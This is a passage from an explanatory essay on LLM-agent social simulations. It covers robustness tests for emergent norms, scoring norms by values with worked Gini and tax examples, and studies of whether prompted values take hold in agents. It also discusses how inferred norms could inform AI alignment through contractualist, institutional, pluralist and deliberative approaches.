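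3. Look at what agents do before they have seen anyone else. If 80 per cent wear ties in the first round, interaction did not produce the pattern. Then test single agents with different histories in their memory, because some preferences appear only after certain experiences.
4. Run versions that name the phenomenon and versions that don't. Replace the familiar content with something invented, such as grey armbands in a fictional workplace. If agents converge on ties but never on armbands, they may be repeating what they have read about offices.
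5. Present the same content as paragraphs, bullet points and tables, change the order of the instructions and the agents' names, and try several models. Repeat each version many times. If a norm appears in ten runs out of ten, its true rate could still be as low as about 74 per cent. Thirty out of thirty would raise that lower limit to about 90 per cent.
6. Change conditions that vary between real offices, such as the number of staff, who can see whom and whether frowning at a colleague has a price. The norm does not have to survive all of these changes, but the claim should specify where it holds.
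7. Give a verdict no broader than the tests. If the norm survives every change of format and also appears with armbands, but only when all agents can see each other, the claim is scope-limited. The researcher can then say that these models develop dress norms in open-plan simulated offices. To say that people would do the same, the researcher would still need to compare the simulation with human data.

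## Giving agents values and scoring norms by them

Robustness tests can show that simulated office workers reliably end up wearing ties, but not whether the dress code is good for them, because nothing in the simulation represents what the workers value. To find out, researchers have to express values as numbers, which they use both to guide agents' behavior and to score the norms agents live under.

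### Measuring values

Schwartz, whose definition of values appeared in the first section, identified ten basic values that people recognise across cultures.

| Value | What matters to someone who holds it |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
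| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or defying their expectations |
| Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The values form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict, so someone who cares a lot about power usually cares less about universalism. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures all ten values. It describes a series of people, such as someone who thinks it important to look after friends, and respondents rate how much each one resembles them on a scale from 1 to 6. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so researchers often subtract each respondent's average from their individual ratings to show which values they put first.

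Other researchers start from the World Values Survey, whose seventh wave asked some 90,000 people in 66 countries roughly 290 questions. Answers to ten of the questions place a person on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and taking part in politics.

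### Putting values into agents

A modeller then has to connect the numbers to behaviour. Noriega and Plaza (2022) describe three ways to do this in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*. An agent can follow a fixed rule in certain situations, learn behaviour that fits the value, or weigh the value each time it chooses what to do.

In their example, a city's households decide how to use water. A household acts only when it has the opportunity, capability and motivation, and its values affect its motivation. If the city subsidises water-saving toilets, a tenant who cares about the environment may still have no right to replace an old toilet, and an owner who cares may be unable to afford a new one. A modeller who inferred values only from purchases would misjudge both households.

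In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Montes, Osman and colleagues object that earlier work often attached values to actions as labels, so agents did not use the values in their reasoning. If a programmer labels "wear a tie" as good for conformity, the agent cannot work out how to conform at the beach.

Researchers can give a language-model agent a value by writing it into the prompt, such as "You value tradition", without specifying how the agent should act on it. The sentence may have no effect or an unintended one, so researchers have to check how it changes the agent's behavior. A value written as a rule always takes effect, though the rule may describe people badly.

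### Scoring a norm by a value

Values can also grade the rules of a society. In this line of work a norm is a rule that an authority lays down, such as a tax, which is narrower than the meaning used so far. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, proposed to score such a rule by simulating a society that follows it. They represent a value as preferences between states of the world. Each step of the simulation gets a number from -1 to 1 for how much better or worse things are afterwards, judged by that value alone. The norm's score is the average:

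score = sum of the preferences over all steps of all simulated histories ÷ total number of steps

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, grade only where each history ends. A function f gives any state a grade from -1 to 1:

score = average of f(final state) over all simulated histories

The two formulas often rank norms in the same order. They do so if the preference between two states is the difference between their grades and all histories have the same length and starting point, because the changes along a history then add up to the last grade minus the first. Neither score then depends on what happens in between, so a society that goes through a famine and fully recovers scores as well as one that never had a famine. Montes and Sierra mention that a designer could instead average the grades of all the states, or take the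 worst.

Their main example is economic equality, which they measure with the Gini index. The index is 0 if everyone has the same and approaches 1 if one person in a large population has everything. For n people:

Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs, counting each pair twice ÷ (2 × n² × average income)

equality grade = 1 - 2 × Gini

Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 60. The differences between pairs are 10, 40 and 50, which add up to 100, or 200 when each pair counts twice. The average income is 30, so the Gini index is 200 ÷ (2 × 9 × 30), or about 0.37.

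A 30 per cent tax collects 3, 6 and 18, or 27 in total, and the government gives 9 back to each person. The incomes become 16, 23 and 51. The differences now add up to 70, and the index is 140 ÷ 540, or 0.26. The equality grade rises from 0.26 to 0.48, so by this value the tax scores 0.22 higher than no tax.

A 100 per cent tax would do better still. Everyone would end up with 30 and the grade would be 1, the maximum, because nobody in the example works less when the government takes everything. Montes and Sierra's own model has the same limitation. Of its 200 agents, 190 always pay their taxes and ten always try to evade them. They chose this to keep the example simple. Their method allows for agents that respond to the rules, but the score is then only as reliable as the modeller's assumptions about how people respond.

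The grade also depends on how long the simulation runs. Suppose the three people carry their money over from round to round, earn nothing new and pay the tax every round. After one round, the grade is 0.33 for a 10 per cent tax and 0.48 for a 30 per cent tax. After ten rounds, the grades are 0.74 and 0.98. After enough rounds both are close to 1, so a researcher who ran the simulation for that long would conclude that the rate hardly matters.

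### When values disagree

Montes and Sierra's second value is fairness, by which they mean that tax evaders should end up poor. The grade is 1 if all evaders finish in the poorest group and -1 if none do. Suppose the middle earner in the three-person example hides an income of 20. Under one rule nobody checks, while under another an inspector catches the evader, who pays the tax plus a fine of half their income. The government shares out the fine along with the taxes.

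| Rule | Incomes afterwards (evader in the middle) | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 14, 27, 49 | 0.48 | -1 |
| Evader pays the tax and a fine | 19.3, 16.3, 54.3 | 0.44 | 1 |

Leaving the evader alone scores slightly better on equality than fining them, because the fine pushes the middle earner to the bottom and a third of it goes to the richest person. But the fine scores much better on fairness.

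Montes and Sierra combine the two grades by multiplying them, and make the result negative if both grades are negative. They want a high score only for societies that do well on both values. But when only one grade is negative, raising the other lowers the combined score. For example, if fairness stays at -0.5 while equality improves from 0.2 to 0.8, the combined score falls from -0.1 to -0.4.

People may also disagree about what a single value means. Sierra and colleagues had two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma under no tax, a flat tax of a third, and a progressive tax that took 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9 but nothing from smaller gains. The players did not get the money back. Sierra and colleagues then scored each of the three options from one player's point of view, using four readings of "equality".

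When that player always cooperated and the other moved at random, the plainest reading of equality, that more equal gains are better, ranked the progressive tax first. It ranked the flat tax the same as no tax, because taking a third of everyone's gains leaves the relative gap unchanged. Two readings that mixed equality with the player's own gain ranked all three taxes equally. The fourth counted only the player's own gain and ranked the progressive tax last. That hardly seems like equality, but the designer can put any definition into the formula.

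In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such definitions are hard to write well, and propose learning them from people's behaviour and from comparisons between courses of action. The program would learn both what a value means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it. Learning them is also difficult, because many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour.

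The score also doesn't measure why people comply. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say the field still lacks measures that distinguish people who have internalized a norm from people who fear punishment. An office dress code would get the same score in both cases if the outcomes were the same. Whether a high score is a reason to adopt a norm is a separate question.

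### Water policy as a test case

Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019), in *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, argue that alignment research needs a shared test problem, as early AI research had chess. They suggest simulated public policy, because policymakers try to build some values into the rules while the people who live under those rules act on their own values. A developer of AI agents faces a similar division between the rules of a platform and the agents that use it.

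Noriega and Plaza work through the case of household water use. The model has a physical part, which includes the water supply, the households and how many litres a shower takes, and a governance part, which includes prices, subsidies and regulations. Census data can supply the households' size and income. The designers then translate each value into something they can measure and influence:

| Step | Example |
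|---|---|
| Choose a value | Sustainability |
| Turn it into a goal | Use less water per person |
| Set a target | A 15% cut in household use over five years |
| Choose the means | Higher prices for heavy users, subsidies for water-saving devices, a publicity campaign |

They propose assessing a policy by its effectiveness (how far it achieves the agreed goals), its adequacy (what side effects its methods have) and its acceptability (how well it fits the values of the people affected). For example, a steep price rise might be effective because it cut water use by 15 per cent. It would be less adequate if large, poor families made most of the cuts, and less acceptable if residents thought water should be cheap for everyone.

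In this case, a city can compare the simulated consumption with its water meter readings. But a match would not validate the values given to the households, because a family may take short showers to protect the river or just to save money.

Perello-Moragues and Noriega also assume that only outcomes matter and that values can be compared with one another. They consider neither assumption essential, but both suit simulation well. The assumptions fit some moral views poorly, such as the belief that a city must never cut off a family's water, whatever the savings, which cannot be expressed as a weight in an average.

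### A community with one value changed

Values can also be the thing that a researcher varies. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, the simulation is called CIVA and starts with 25 agents that run on GPT-4o. Each day goes like this:

1. Every agent takes in its surroundings, recalls the last three days and exchanges messages with agents it can see.
2. It commits to one of three factories, explores, rests, or spends resources to create a new resident.
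3. It may also give resources away, attack someone or propose that two factories merge.
4. Each factory divides its output equally among its workers. Every agent then uses up about one unit, and any agent that cannot do so dies.

The factories have a combined capacity of 25 units a day, but a factory with only six workers runs at half its capacity, so workers have to gather in large enough numbers without overcrowding. Output always falls a little short of capacity, so the community cannot quite feed all its original members, who start with about a week's reserves.

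Zhang and colleagues gave every agent a short text for or against one of Schwartz's ten values and ran each version three times. Their main measure was the average population over the run, as a share of the starting population.

| Change made to all agents | What happened to the population |
|---|---|
| Security or benevolence removed | It quickly collapsed |
| Security or benevolence emphasised | It stayed stable |
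| Power or stimulation emphasised | It stayed low |
| Tradition removed | It grew briefly, then levelled off |
| Conformity emphasised or removed | Little changed |

The collapse without benevolence is not very surprising, because the text against benevolence tells agents to focus on their "own advantage", which is close to telling them to cause the collapse. The rules also make violence attractive. An attack on an equally rich agent succeeds half the time, and the attacker takes everything the victim has. If the attack fails, nothing happens, so the only danger is that the victim retaliates.

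The results for power are more informative. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues changed the value of half the agents and varied the starting population from 3 to 33. They estimated the population a community tends to return to and the lower one below which it tends to die out. The gap between them is roughly how many residents a community can lose and still recover. The gap was 19 with no value text, 5.4 when half the agents rejected benevolence and 11.2 when half rejected power. Agents that rejected power insisted so strictly on equality that they had little incentive to expand, so too little interest in power could harm a community, as could too much.

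When half the agents rejected tradition, the gap widened slightly, to 21.4. Agents without tradition accepted newcomers more readily, and the population count includes residents the agents create. But emphasising tradition made agents cooperate more and share wealth more equally, raising the community's equality score from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect equality. A designer would therefore discourage tradition if they scored communities by population but encourage it if they scored them by equality.

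Zhang and colleagues also looked for tipping points by giving a value to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the agents. The main text reports an abrupt change at about 25 per cent when agents reject benevolence and at about 75 per cent when they embrace power. The appendix reports the changes for benevolence at about 50 per cent, and reports that communities were close to extinction when half the agents embraced power. Each run had only 15 agents, so each step changed about four of them, and there were only three runs at each level. The results suggest that the effect is uneven, but there is too little data to locate a threshold.

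The general pattern also appeared with a model from Mistral, and the result for benevolence held with 100 agents. All these tests measure survival in one artificial economy, where food is scarce and nobody enforces laws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions make benevolence unusually important. Other values might matter more in a rich society with a police force.

### Checking that the values took hold

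To check their prompts, Zhang and colleagues had the models fill in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. GPT-4o scored 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence with no text about values in the prompt, 5.9 with text in favour of benevolence and 1.2 with text against it. Because the score was already near the maximum without any text, most of the difference between the two communities comes from the text against benevolence.

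The check also covered related values. Schwartz's theory predicts that if a prompt raises power, neighbouring values will rise and opposing ones will fall. About half of these related values moved in the predicted direction, which is about what chance would produce, although Zhang and colleagues call it high. The prompts therefore changed the intended value without giving the agents a humanlike set of priorities.

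In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) looked for agents' values in conversation, which is a harder test than a questionnaire for a model just prompted with "You value power". They built 1,238 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, each with a high, medium or low position on the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Each persona also included details such as age, religion and job, and a randomly chosen style of argument. Pairs of agents from different cultures then held 3,895 conversations on topics such as the retirement age or limits on farmers' water use. After each conversation, the agent stored a summary that influenced its later ones.

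Another language model read each agent's first two conversations and judged which values it expressed. The strict standard required the agent to lean clearly towards its assigned side, while the lenient standard also accepted a balanced position. Drift means the judgement changed when the model considered the agent's whole history.

| Model | Expressed assigned values, strict | Expressed assigned values, lenient | Drifted later, strict |
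|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% |

Under the strict standard, more than half of the personas failed from the start with every model, while only about 2 to 6 per cent drifted later. The low drift offers limited reassurance because an agent that starts with the wrong values and keeps them counts as stable. Drift is also harder to detect because the whole history includes the first two conversations, out of an average of about six.

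The failures were systematic. The share of agents with traditional and survival values rose from 10 per cent to 18 per cent with GPT-4o and to over 37 per cent with the other two models. The share with moderate values on both dimensions fell from 20 per cent to between 7 and 13 per cent. A study of public opinion using such agents would therefore have too few moderates, however many agents it included.

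Agents with a persuasive style were much more likely to fail, perhaps because trying to win the argument displaced the values they were supposed to argue from. Personal details may also interfere. When Atif and colleagues removed them and left only the values, strict success rose to 71 per cent with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with Gemini, but only to 39 per cent with Gemma. However, this test used 82 personas spread evenly over the possible combinations of values, unlike the full sample, so the different mix of personas may explain part of the rise.

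The percentages are rough. On 40 conversations, the judge and two human readers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.41 out of 1. Many topics concerned wages, prices and benefits, which might make anyone sound concerned with economic security. Atif and colleagues also had no comparable conversations between the survey's real respondents. A reader might fail to guess many of those people's values from two discussions about farm prices.

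Even so, researchers can misread a simulation if they assume that agents act on the values they were assigned. Suppose a researcher gives 75 per cent of agents a taste for power and the community collapses. If only 44 per cent of those agents act on it, the community collapsed with just 33 per cent of all agents seeking power, and the reported tipping point is more than twice the real one. If a value seems to make no difference, like conformity in CIVA, it may be unimportant, or the agents may have ignored it.

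CIVA is less exposed to this problem than simulations with detailed personas because its prompts describe only values. The collapse without benevolence also shows that the prompts had a strong effect. But its check relied on questionnaires, and Atif and colleagues' results suggest checking behavior too. A researcher could ask someone who has not seen the prompts to read what the agents say and do in the first few days. The researcher could then report how many agents were given each value and how many acted on it.

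## From simulated norms to human values

Suppose a simulation perfectly reproduced the behavior of an office's staff, including how often they wear ties, which open collars they frown at and how they react when the manager relaxes the dress code. A developer could use it to predict what the staff will do, but would need further assumptions to conclude what they value or how an AI system should treat them. A better simulation could not supply most of those assumptions.

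### The same behaviour from different motives

The accountant may wear a tie out of approval, fear or habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyse this kind of ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by dividing a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it, and the planner turns those numbers into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both parts, but several very different pairs always fit.

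| Reading of the accountant | Value of tie / open collar | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves ties and chooses well | 1 / 0 | Picks the highest value | Tie |
| Hates ties and always chooses badly | -1 / 0 | Picks the lowest value | Tie |
| Values nothing | 0 / 0 | Wears a tie regardless | Tie |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation does not help. Neither does a perfect simulation, which would only reproduce the same behaviour.

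Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help here because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A program that describes the accountant's behaviour needs only a few more lines to become any of the three pairs in the table. A realistic account, with a wish for security, some laziness and a poor memory for meetings, takes a longer program. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same length in which every value is reversed and the planner reverses them back. This part of the argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language that favours the realistic account.

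The ambiguity can lead to large losses when an AI system acts on its guess about the reward function. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Yet people judge each other's motives every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about how values lead to behaviour. An AI system would need similar assumptions, which they call normative because no observation can supply them.

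One possible difference between norms and desires is that norms are shared while desires belong to individuals. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) uses this difference to tell them apart. Suppose one person in ten enjoys picking up litter, a norm would lead eight in ten to do it, and you think there is a 10 per cent chance that such a norm exists. If you see one person pick up litter, the chance rises to 47 per cent. A second person raises it to 88 per cent and a third to 98 per cent. The chance keeps rising because each person's behaviour is evidence about the same norm, whereas one person's enjoyment is little evidence of another's.

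However, a taste that everyone shared would look just like a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add the stronger assumption that other agents comply with the norms and act as if they were certain what the norms are. This makes the inference much easier but doesn't account for people who are unsure and have to guess.

Neither method separates approval from fear as reasons for following a rule. To do that, researchers have to change people's reasons, as Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) did in *Why people follow rules*, a series of experiments with 14,034 participants. Each participant moved a circle across a screen and lost money every second. The rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost participants about half their earnings, no other participant was watching, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. The researchers then added reasons to obey.

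| Situation | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| No outside reason to wait | 55% |
| Breaking the rule also cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| As above, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| As above, but with a 90% chance | 78% |

The first row suggests that most of the 78 per cent of people who stayed in line in the last row would have waited even without fear. Reading the last row alone could give the impression that fear kept them all there.

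In another test, participants said whether they would wait at the light if various shares of other people did. About 20 per cent would always wait, 34 per cent would never wait, and 31 per cent would wait only if enough others did. The rest gave less regular answers. Gächter and colleagues treat people who always wait as having an intrinsic respect for rules. This differs from valuing what a rule protects, because waiting at a light on a screen protects nothing.

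Similar changes could separate the accountant's motives:

| Why the accountant wears a tie | What should make the accountant stop |
|---|---|
| Fear of the manager | The manager can no longer find out |
| Colleagues' expectations | Most colleagues stop wearing ties and no longer mind |
| Concern for the firm | Clients turn out not to care |
| Habit | A break in routine, such as a new job with no dress code |
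| Approval of formal dress | None of these |

Gächter and colleagues did not test habit, which could also explain some of the unconditional obedience. A researcher could make all of these changes in a simulation, but the results would reflect whatever motives the agents already had, so the evidence has to come from people. Even with that evidence, when the accountant takes off the tie because the manager is away, the researcher has to assume that this is what the accountant wants and not the opposite.

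### What a group enforces

Even if researchers find out why each person complies, the group may still enforce a norm that most of its members reject, as the disbelievers did in the Emperor's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues give a political example, in which people think it inappropriate to discuss politics and so never learn how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. A simulation that reproduced their silence exactly would fit just as well if they supported the regime.

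The obvious remedy is to ask people in private. A defender of the simulation could reply that enforcement is sometimes better evidence than private feeling, because people may want a rule even though they dislike obeying it. Many people, for example, vote for taxes they don't enjoy paying. Researchers therefore have to ask people both whether they would like to be free of the rule themselves and whether they would want everyone to be free of it.

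Stated approval of a rule can also exceed compliance with it. When Gächter and colleagues asked people how most others would judge breaking the traffic light rule, 90 per cent said others would find it inappropriate. In comparable experiments, about 40 per cent of participants broke it.

### Which norms last

Leibo and colleagues cite research on necessary but unrewarding tasks, which found that women volunteer for them, are asked to do them, and agree to do them more often than men. Suppose that in one office women always take the minutes. A woman who takes them loses 2 points for the effort, while one who refuses loses 3 because others frown at her. Women do better to take the minutes, and the men have no reason to offer, so the norm is stable.

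The payoffs would be the same if men always took the minutes, or if left-handed people did. They explain why the office keeps whichever norm it has, but they aren't evidence that the norm is good. The same is true of any simulation in which agents copy whoever is doing well.

Still, a norm's survival may be some evidence of its benefits. Leibo and colleagues suggest that societies may have been under pressure to invent or imitate ways of supporting cooperation, and that groups can try out new norms locally, with others adopting the successful ones. A norm with such a history probably solves some problem, as the office's norm does by getting the minutes taken.

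A norm that spreads by copying need not solve a problem fairly, because its spread depends on the gains of those who are free to copy. Slavery imposed enormous losses on enslaved people, but those losses did little to weaken it while others controlled the rules. Leibo and colleagues give slavery as an example of behaviour that people once considered appropriate and now consider abhorrent. They also note that a norm can benefit one group while harming a wider region.

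### Whose values an average counts

Suppose the office has six men and four women, who rate two arrangements out of 10.

| Arrangement | Each man's rating | Each woman's rating | Average with 6 men and 4 women | Average with 5 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women take the minutes | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Everyone takes turns | 6 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.25 |

If a woman replaces one man, the office's values appear to change, even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

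A simulation can match an average fairly well while getting each group's opinions wrong. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 640 simulated Koreans with national surveys. One question was whether to tackle environmental problems mainly through tougher penalties or through voluntary efforts. Overall, 43 per cent of the agents and 54 per cent of the real people favoured penalties. Support among the agents was lowest in those aged 60 and over, at 32 per cent, but 53 per cent of real people that age favoured penalties, a slightly higher share than among real people aged 19 to 29.

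Across all eight questions, the agents got the direction of the difference between two groups right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51. Agents within the same group also disagreed too little. When Jang and colleagues gave agents one of the original questionnaires, two agents of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of answers almost half the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent of the time for two people matched in the same way.

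When one AI system serves many people, someone has to combine their views, and an average at least counts everyone equally. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the full range of ratings and stating which rule produced the answer. An office that preferred the arrangement with the highest minimum rating would choose taking turns, whose lowest rating is 6 rather than 4. But no survey or simulation can settle which rule to use, or whether the cleaners in the same building should also get to rate the arrangements.

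### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless some further premise connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of this problem, because getting from behaviour to a reward function requires assumptions that are not in the behaviour. Someone who overcame that difficulty would meet Hume's problem again at the next step. Even if everyone in the office sincerely wanted women to take the minutes, it would still be an open question whether an AI assistant should ask them to. The argument that it should has three parts:

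1. People in this office expect a woman to take the minutes.
2. An assistant should do what the people it serves expect.
3. Therefore the assistant should ask a woman.

A simulation can support only the first statement. Any advice arguably needs some premise like the second, and a widely accepted one may be good enough for most purposes. But most people would accept the second statement only with an exception, such as "unless that would be unfair to someone", and the minutes fall under that exception.

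An AI system also differs from the people whose norms it learns. An office can let anyone email the whole staff because writing emails takes time. An assistant that sent a thousand emails a day would be following the same norm but would make it unworkable.

### Norms or agreements as the target

Some researchers respond by aiming AI systems at norms or agreements instead of trying to find the values underneath. The minutes norm is a useful test of their proposals because it is harmful, stable and widely enforced. Suppose almost everyone in the office, including most of the women, frowns at a woman who refuses to take the minutes, and an AI assistant has to choose who takes them at each meeting.

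Edelman and Tan, in *Modeling Socially Embedded Agents & AI*, object to models in which people have fixed preferences unaffected by the society around them. In their view, people's choices reflect social norms and strategy as well as underlying values, which they can revise. They see simulating people with language models as one way to study this social context.

Tan Zhi-Xuan has developed this into a contractualist approach to alignment. Contractualism is the view that moral rules are the ones people could justify to one another. On this approach, an AI system follows the norms of its role, and the people affected decide those norms together. For example, a system managing an energy grid might have to treat all citizens fairly, while a personal assistant might have to protect its user's privacy. The ideal standard is what people would agree to after reasoning together as equals. Real agreements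 are incomplete, so the system has to work out what they imply and, ideally, what purpose they serve.

An assistant that only complied with the existing norm would pick a woman every time. One that considered the norm's purpose could recognise that meetings need minutes but anyone can take them, and that women have good reason to reject the arrangement. It would suggest taking turns and wait for the staff to approve, because Tan proposes that AI systems may help people to change norms but should not change them on their own.

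This is a good answer, but it relies on the idea of justification between equals, which did not come from the simulated norm. If the staff refused to change, the assistant would also have to choose between the agreement they actually reached and the one they ought to have reached.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the study of silly rules, puts more weight on existing institutions. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on her work to argue that AI agents need "normative competence". A competent agent notices social sanctions, works out which behaviour provoked them and adjusts what it does next.

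The underlying theory treats social order as an equilibrium in which ordinary people take the trouble to punish the same things. To coordinate, they need a shared custom or institution, such as a court, for classifying behaviour as punishable or not. The classification has to be stable enough for people to plan around, yet able to change. For example, people once accepted that a business could refuse customers because of their race, but a change in the law altered what they could expect.

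In the office, a competent assistant would quickly learn to pick women. The essay also calls for agents that help enforce norms, so the assistant might even start to show disapproval of women who refuse. The theory's defence is that an office is part of a larger order. The essay notes that religious groups may set many rules for their own members but may not violate federal anti-discrimination law. An assistant that recognised such a law's authority could refuse to follow the office's norm, and could adapt as soon as the law changed.

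That protection depends on the law being better than the custom, so it would have failed where slavery was legal. The essay's definition of a democratic order excludes slavery, because it requires institutions that reflect everyone's equal worth and that members can reshape. But this requirement is a moral standard, which an agent could not learn merely by detecting sanctions.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that people share a hidden set of values for AI to discover. They think societies contain deep disagreements and hold together through norms, courts and other ways of managing conflict. Aligning AI with everyone's supposed true values could let one group impose its own. They would rather develop many AI systems that behave appropriately in different communities, and keep people who lose out from a decision engaged in society.

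By this account, picking a woman is appropriate in the office, though Leibo and colleagues say explicitly that appropriate does not mean morally good. Their concern for people who lose out gives the women a claim to be heard. This concern helps less if complaining is also inappropriate, because then there is no visible conflict to resolve. Of the three proposals, this one is the most realistic about disagreement, but it helps least with a harmful norm that people no longer question.

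### Simulating deliberation

Another response is to simulate what people would conclude after careful discussion, instead of how they ordinarily behave. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Leibo and colleagues object that this treats moral disagreement as a result of misunderstanding or too little thought, when it may be permanent.

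Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, describes a more modest step in the same direction. It builds on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one can take weeks and hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is impractical when a chatbot faces millions of questions about values. Leike would approximate the process in four steps:

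1. Collect questions that involve values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss the questions, with AI help on matters of fact, and record what they say. Each person also writes a page or two about their life and outlook.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that background.
4. For a new question, let simulated participants discuss it and combine their conclusions.

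A user who disliked an answer could press a button to start such a discussion, read it and join in. Leike wants humans to remain involved in important decisions and would keep checking the simulated results against real mini-publics. He also acknowledges that nobody would be responsible for a bad decision, that most people would not understand the technology, and that a democratic process can still produce a poor result. To keep representing people's current values, the system would have to record new discussions after real people changed their minds, so moral progress would be no faster than it is now.

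Jang and colleagues tested how closely simulated discussion matches real discussion. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Such polls survey citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue. The researchers used survey records of 498 real respondents to build agents with each of six language models. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

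| Stage | Real panel | Agents, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57% | 29–89% |
| After reading the arguments | 59% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31–49% |
| After the same rounds without hearing the others | – | 28–49% |

The real discussion barely changed the panel's overall view, but every model's agents ended with a majority against. The agents' views shifted about as much when they could not hear each other. They were less likely to accept an argument attributed to another participant than one with no source. When the argument was attributed to the agents themselves, 81 to 93 per cent switched sides.

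These agents had only five facts about each person and were not trained on recorded discussions, which Leike's method would require. Their debate was also much more limited than the panel's three-day session with experts. The results therefore do not rule out Leike's method, but they show that a transcript full of reasons and replies is poor evidence that discussion changed anyone's mind.

Simulated deliberation could help in the office by raising the question of why it is always a woman, which nobody asks aloud. The method of combining views could also help. One option Leike mentions is quadratic voting, in which one vote on an issue costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine. If six men who care slightly spend one credit each and four women who care strongly spend four each, the women win eight votes to six, whereas they would lose six to four under ordinary voting.

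But women who had come to accept the norm might spend nothing. A model trained on discussions among people who take the norm for granted could reproduce that acceptance. A model whose general training led it to condemn such norms might reject this one at once, whatever the staff would have decided. Only a real discussion in the office could show which result was closer to the staff's own decision.

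### Letting people accept or reject

The most cautious response is to use simulations to produce hypotheses and proposals, and let real people decide. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes attempts to go further and represent individuals in a democratic procedure by predicting their judgements about policies. Predicting that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement, because they can refuse for a reason nobody foresaw.

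Simulated people may also agree too easily. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent simulated citizens and draft policies on groups of AI agents that act together. In 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible round. To produce real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

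The budget discussions had a different weakness. Simulated citizens got results closer to what they wanted if their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers, spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. The outcome therefore depended partly on how people instructed their agents and which model they had.

The researchers then invited 746 people to try three processes. In the first, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget. In the second, an agent interviewed them and argued on their behalf. In the third, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents. Most preferred to take part themselves, but being represented by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the first process and the third, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. Anthis and colleagues recommend such agents as an "amplifier of human input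 rather than a replacement". People's satisfaction with a process does not show that its results are right, and the other participants were AI agents rather than members of the public.

Jang and colleagues likewise suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments for people to consider. Their agents gave varied reasons for both sides, but the researchers had no data to check whether the agents had missed arguments that real people make. A simulation used this way does not have to predict anyone's conclusion, because even an unrealistic debate can contain a good argument, which readers can judge for themselves.

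The office staff could vote on options generated by a simulation, such as taking turns, paying a clerk or keeping the present arrangement. The harmful norm might still survive, because six men could outvote four women, and some women might vote for the norm in a show of hands to avoid more frowns. A secret ballot would remove that pressure, but the men would still have a majority. The office could therefore require the consent of whoever carries the burden, but it would have to adopt that rule because it seemed fair, since the rule doesn't follow from the simulation or the vote. People without a vote would still be unprotected, as enslaved people were.

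Nobody can vote on every choice an assistant makes, so the staff would have to approve general rules. If they agreed to take turns, the assistant could apply that rule to every meeting, and anyone who found it unfair would know whom to ask for another vote.

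## Training AI systems on simulated social interaction

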